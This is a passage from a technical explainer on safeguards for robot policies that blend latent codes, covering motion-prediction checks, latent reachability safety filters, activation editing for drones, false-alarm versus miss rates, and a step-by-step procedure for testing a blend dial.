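However, this check can't catch a linear blend of two accepted codes, because the codes within a given distance d of the average form a convex set, which contains every linear blend of its members. If the training codes form two equal clusters with a gap between them, like the robot arm's pushing codes in the earlier example, the midpoint between the clusters even counts as the most familiar code, because it is the overall average.

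A check on the distance to the nearest training code would flag this midpoint. But it would also flag blends that work, such as PADL's intermediate speeds, because an unfamiliar code can still produce a good movement.

### Checking the predicted motion

Li, Stanger-Jones and colleagues (2024), in *FLD*, check the motion instead, using a method called Fourier Latent Dynamics. It relies on the fact that walking and running repeat. An encoder reads about one second of movement and turns it into eight signals, each approximated by a wave:

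signal at time t = a sin(2π(ft + φ)) + b

The amplitude a is the size of the wave, the frequency f is the number of cycles per second, and the offset b is the level around which the wave oscillates. The phase φ is the current position in the cycle. In a steady gait, only the phase changes much, so the 24 frequencies, amplitudes and offsets describe the whole gait, and the eight phases identify the current point in it.

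To predict the next frame, the program advances each phase by f × 0.02, because frames are 0.02 seconds apart. A decoder then turns the waves back into the body's speed, tilt and joint positions. Training penalises the squared error of these predictions up to 50 frames ahead, which pushes the network towards settings that stay constant throughout a motion.

A natural way to blend two gaits is to average the frequency and amplitude of each signal. Suppose one signal has a frequency of 2 and an amplitude of 0.2 for stepping on the spot, and a frequency of 1 and an amplitude of 0.6 for striding. The halfway blend is a single wave with a frequency of 1.5 and an amplitude of 0.4. Averaging the waves themselves would instead superimpose two rhythms that drift in and out of step.

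Li and colleagues tested this with a simulated humanoid that had learned from recordings of people jogging, running, stepping, turning and striding. As they moved the settings linearly from stepping to striding, the humanoid changed gradually from quick steps with little forward speed to slower steps that carried it forward faster. This is encouraging for the first of the four tests, but it covers only one pair of gaits, and they report no fall rate.

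They also measured the effect of training on codes between the recordings. A policy trained only on the recordings' codes scored 0.88 out of 1 for following the recorded motions, but 0.72 for motions drawn at random from the whole range of settings. Training on random codes raised the score for random motions to 0.80 and lowered the score for recorded motions to 0.83. This is more direct evidence than the failed dance blends that training coverage matters, although the scores measure how accurately the robot followed a motion, not how often it fell.

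The safeguard applies when a user supplies a motion for the robot to copy:

1. The program stores the latest stretch of the proposed motion.
2. It encodes the earliest part to get the frequencies, amplitudes, offsets and phases.
3. It predicts the rest by advancing the phases, and compares this with the proposal.
4. If the error is below a threshold based on the training data, the robot follows the proposal. Otherwise, it continues its last accepted motion.

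In a demonstration, the user's motion changed every two seconds and included a spin kick very unlike the training data. The prediction error exceeded the threshold, so the program rejected the kick and the robot kept striding forward. Li and colleagues don't report how often the check rejects safe motions or accepts dangerous ones.

A low prediction error is evidence that the robot can perform a motion, but it doesn't prove the motion is safe. The network receives no information about obstacles, so a steady stride towards a wall would pass the check. The check could also reject a harmless movement that doesn't repeat, such as bending down to pick something up, because waves with constant settings describe it poorly.

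A check on how predictable a motion is could also miss bad blends. A blend of two sets of settings still describes steady waves, so the resulting motion may be easy to predict even if the robot can't perform it. Li and colleagues warn that the space of settings can contain regions whose motions are too difficult to learn.

Cho and colleagues add two checks of this kind. Their system converts a command into a latent code, then generates a short motion from that code. The first check makes tiny changes to the code in 16 random directions and measures how strongly the motion-generating network responds. If the response varies too much between directions, the robot stands instead of performing the motion. Motions with higher variation were harder for the robot to follow, even for ordinary commands. But the variation predicted falls only weakly with the main controller, scoring 0.617 on a scale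 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With other controllers, it scored up to 0.899.

The last check rejects any motion that exceeds the limits on joint position, speed or acceleration. This protects the motors but can't ensure balance. The three checks together take about 4 milliseconds. On a real Unitree G1, they blocked a "double backflip", and the robot stood until the next command. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that designers can also filter the policy's commands before the robot executes them.

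### Checking whether failure is still avoidable

By the time a camera shows sweets falling out of a bag, it is too late to prevent the spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore estimate whether the robot can still avoid failure. They train a world model, a network that encodes camera images as a state s and predicts the next state s′ after each possible action. A classifier gives each state a score ℓ(s), which is negative if a failure is visible. Another network then learns a safety value:

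V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), highest V(s′) that any action can reach }

For example, if nothing has spilled yet, ℓ(s) might be 0.8. But if even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.2, then V(s) is −0.2, and a spill is unavoidable. During use, the filter predicts the state that the policy's next action would produce. If that state's value is too low, the filter replaces the action with the safest one it has learned. In practice, the filter uses a slightly modified formula and learns the values by trial and error inside the world model.

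In one simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In a run where both neighbouring blocks fell, the safety value became negative at time step 14, when they began to tip, and the classifier detected the failure at step 28. Across 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

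Nakamura and colleagues then used a real robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 attempts, including 150 in which a person deliberately spilled the sweets. They also trained a policy to lift a sealed bag by its closed end, so that it would spill the sweets when the bag was open.

| Policy | Lifts with a spill, no filter | Lifts with a spill, with filter |
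|---|---|---|
| Careless | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Careful | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Three of the four remaining spills were single Skittles, and the fourth was 24% of the bag's contents. Without the filter, the careless policy often spilled about 85% of them. The careful policy could still lift the bag with the filter on, so the filter wasn't blocking everything. The filter also worked with differently coloured Skittles bags, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which were stiffer. The world model had probably learned how a Skittles bag moves and applied this to the M&M's bags, which move differently.

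The filter doesn't depend on how the policy chose its action, so it could also monitor a blend. However, a blend might take the robot into states where the world model predicts badly. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a hazard that was absent from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so the filter detects no danger. To prevent this, Seo et al. train several networks on the same prediction task and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure.

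But the networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch that made a simulated car move 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement hardly changed, and the car crashed. Their filter instead compares each prediction with what the cameras show next. If recent errors are large, it uses the lowest safety value among all states within a certain distance of the prediction. For instance, if the predicted state has a value of 0.4 but a nearby one has 0.1, a filter with a threshold of 0.2 will intervene. VAE-Loco's planner used a similar signal when it shortened its swing time after a shove.

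Cao and Bansal compared four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images were delayed, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best. In a separate simulation with altered timing, the method of Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures, but the robot often stalled because the method treated so many states as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's method reacts to errors that have already occurred, so it may respond too late if the first large error is the accident itself.

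*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applied a safety filter based on a world model to a real Unitree G1 humanoid that had to avoid obstacles.

### Making the policy react earlier

In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) change the activations inside the policy so that the policy itself produces a safer action, rather than overriding its action.

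In one system, a policy flies small drones through a room full of obstacles. At each time step, a classifier examines 30 activations and predicts whether a collision is likely within the next 250 steps. If it warns of a collision three times in a row, a second network predicts what the activations would be ten steps later on a flight that ends in a collision. The program replaces the real activations with the predicted ones. The policy then reacts as though the danger were closer and turns away sooner.

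Das and colleagues tested this in simulation with eight drones at a time, in 2,600 setups where the original policy had at least one collision.

| Activations replaced | Total collisions | Setups without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,623 | 0 |
| Those about obstacles and other drones | 583 | 2,175 |
| All 30, including those about the drone's own motion | 67,951 | 128 |

The best version of the safeguard removed about 90% of the collisions and made 83.7% of the setups collision-free. But the safeguard can also cause collisions. Replacing the activations about a drone's own motion made it fly unstably and caused 12 times as many collisions as no editing. Predicting 30 steps ahead instead of 10 led to 60,547 collisions.

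The share of drones that reached their goals without colliding rose only from 58% to 64%, so at least a fifth of the drones avoided collisions but didn't reach their goals.

The original policy collided in every setup, so these results don't measure how often editing disrupts flights that would have been safe. Das and colleagues say editing rarely activates on safe flights, because the classifier is 99.3% accurate on them. They also demonstrated the method on up to four real drones at once. The original policy hit obstacles and the edited policy reached its goals, but they didn't report collision rates for these flights.

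### False alarms and missed failures

A filter that refuses every action never misses a failure, so a filter's miss rate means little without its false alarm rate. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) compared three filters at the same miss rate. In their tests, a planner pushed a simulated ball through a maze with a randomly placed block, and the filter could brake the ball instead of allowing a push.

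Each filter gives an action a danger score and refuses it if the score reaches a threshold. To miss at most 2% of dangerous actions on average, the researchers took 598 known examples and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score, since 0.02 × (598 + 1) = 11.98, which rounds down to 11. The 2% limit is guaranteed only if new dangers come from the same distribution as the examples, and a blend could create dangers that don't.

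| What the filter's encoder learned to predict | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block missed |
|---|---|---|
| The next state | 30.2% | 15.3% |
| The next state and danger | 31.8% | 11.6% |
| Danger only | 16.1% | 2.9% |

The first encoder discarded the block's position, although the block was visible in the images. Its filter was tested on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was. The same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other, and the filter never judged both correctly. The filter still met the 2% limit because the limit is an average over all dangers, and it rarely missed the walls. A filter could likewise have a good average on a robot's ordinary movements and miss most of the failures caused by blending.

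The planner reached 72% of the reachable goals with the third filter, the same as with no filter, but only 39% and 32% with the other two.

The table below compares the main checks. Their error rates come from different tasks, so they don't show which check is best.

| Check | False alarms | Missed failures | Needs examples of failure? | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command similarity (Cho and colleagues) | 3.7% of ordinary commands | Passes any linear blend of accepted codes | No | Rejects most unfamiliar commands |
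| Motion prediction (Li and colleagues) | Unknown, but likely for movements that don't repeat | Unknown, but can't detect obstacles | No | Rejected the spin kick |
| Avoidable failure (Nakamura and colleagues) | 2.1% of states for a simulated car | 0.3% of states for the car; 4 of 15 careless lifts | Yes | Coped with new colours but not stiffer bags |
| Activation editing (Das and colleagues) | Rare on safe flights | Collisions in 16.3% of difficult setups | Yes | Worked in a few real flights after training in simulation |

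A safeguard that correctly rejects a blend also needs a safe alternative. Braking works for a ball in a maze, but a humanoid that switches to a standing pose mid-leap could fall.

### How far can a code move from a tested one?

Testing a code also provides some information about its neighbours. Suppose the robot's path at a tested code z₀ clears every obstacle by a margin of m metres, and changing the code by one unit never moves any point on the path by more than L metres. For a nearby code z,

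shift in the path ≤ L × ‖z − z₀‖

The shift stays within the margin m if L × ‖z − z₀‖ is at most m, so the code can change by up to m/L from the tested code z₀. If L is 0.6 metres per unit and the margin is 0.3 metres, the limit is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 units. If the endpoints are 4 units apart, this is a change of 0.125 in λ in either direction. Four tests, at λ = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, would then cover the whole line if the margin is at least 0.3 metres in each.

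For example, the robot that could pass an obstacle on either side cleared it by 0.5 metres at λ = 0, and its path moved 2 metres as λ went from 0 to 1. The limit on λ is therefore 0.5/2 = 0.25, which is exactly where the collisions began.

L is hard to know. Tests can show that L is at least a certain size, but they can't rule out a steeper change between two tested codes. Small differences can also grow during a run. If each time step increases a difference by 10%, it will be about 117 times as large after 50 steps.

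Contact makes this worse, because a step that is a millimetre lower may catch on a kerb. Abrupt switches also make it worse. When the robot passed the obstacle on the left at λ = 0.49 and on the right at λ = 0.51, its path moved 2 metres for a change of 0.02, so L is at least 100 metres per unit of λ there. An estimate of L from values of λ where the path changes slowly would be too low and would make the blend look safer than it is.

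The limit also covers only the path's position, so a blend can stay well clear of every obstacle and still move too fast or spill a cup of water.

### Testing the whole range

These problems suggest a practical way to test a dial before anyone relies on it:

1. Choose the limits in advance, including those on clearance, speed, force and tilt.
2. Start in simulation, then use the real robot with a harness or soft obstacles.
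3. Test both endpoints and evenly spaced settings between them, such as every 0.1. Hold each setting constant and repeat it from several starting positions.
4. Compare neighbouring settings. If their paths or other measurements differ sharply, or if a safety margin is small, test the setting halfway between them.
5. Keep halving the interval until the differences are small. If a large difference remains however close the settings are, treat it as a jump and block that part of the range, with some room on either side.
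6. Sweep the dial in both directions, because a setting that is safe when held constant can fail during a transition.
7. Repeat the tests if the load, floor or surroundings change.

Step 4 compares the paths because checking only for collisions could miss the problem. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left up to λ = 0.52 and on the right from λ = 0.54, and hits it in between. Tests at intervals of 0.1 would find no collisions. But the paths at 0.5 and 0.6 pass on opposite sides of the obstacle, so the tester tries 0.55. That path safely passes on the right, so the tester then tries 0.525, and the robot hits the obstacle.

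This method can still miss a narrow range of settings that cause failures if the behaviour looks the same on both sides of it. Adding random settings helps, but the number of runs limits what a tester can conclude. If 100 independent runs at random settings produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.
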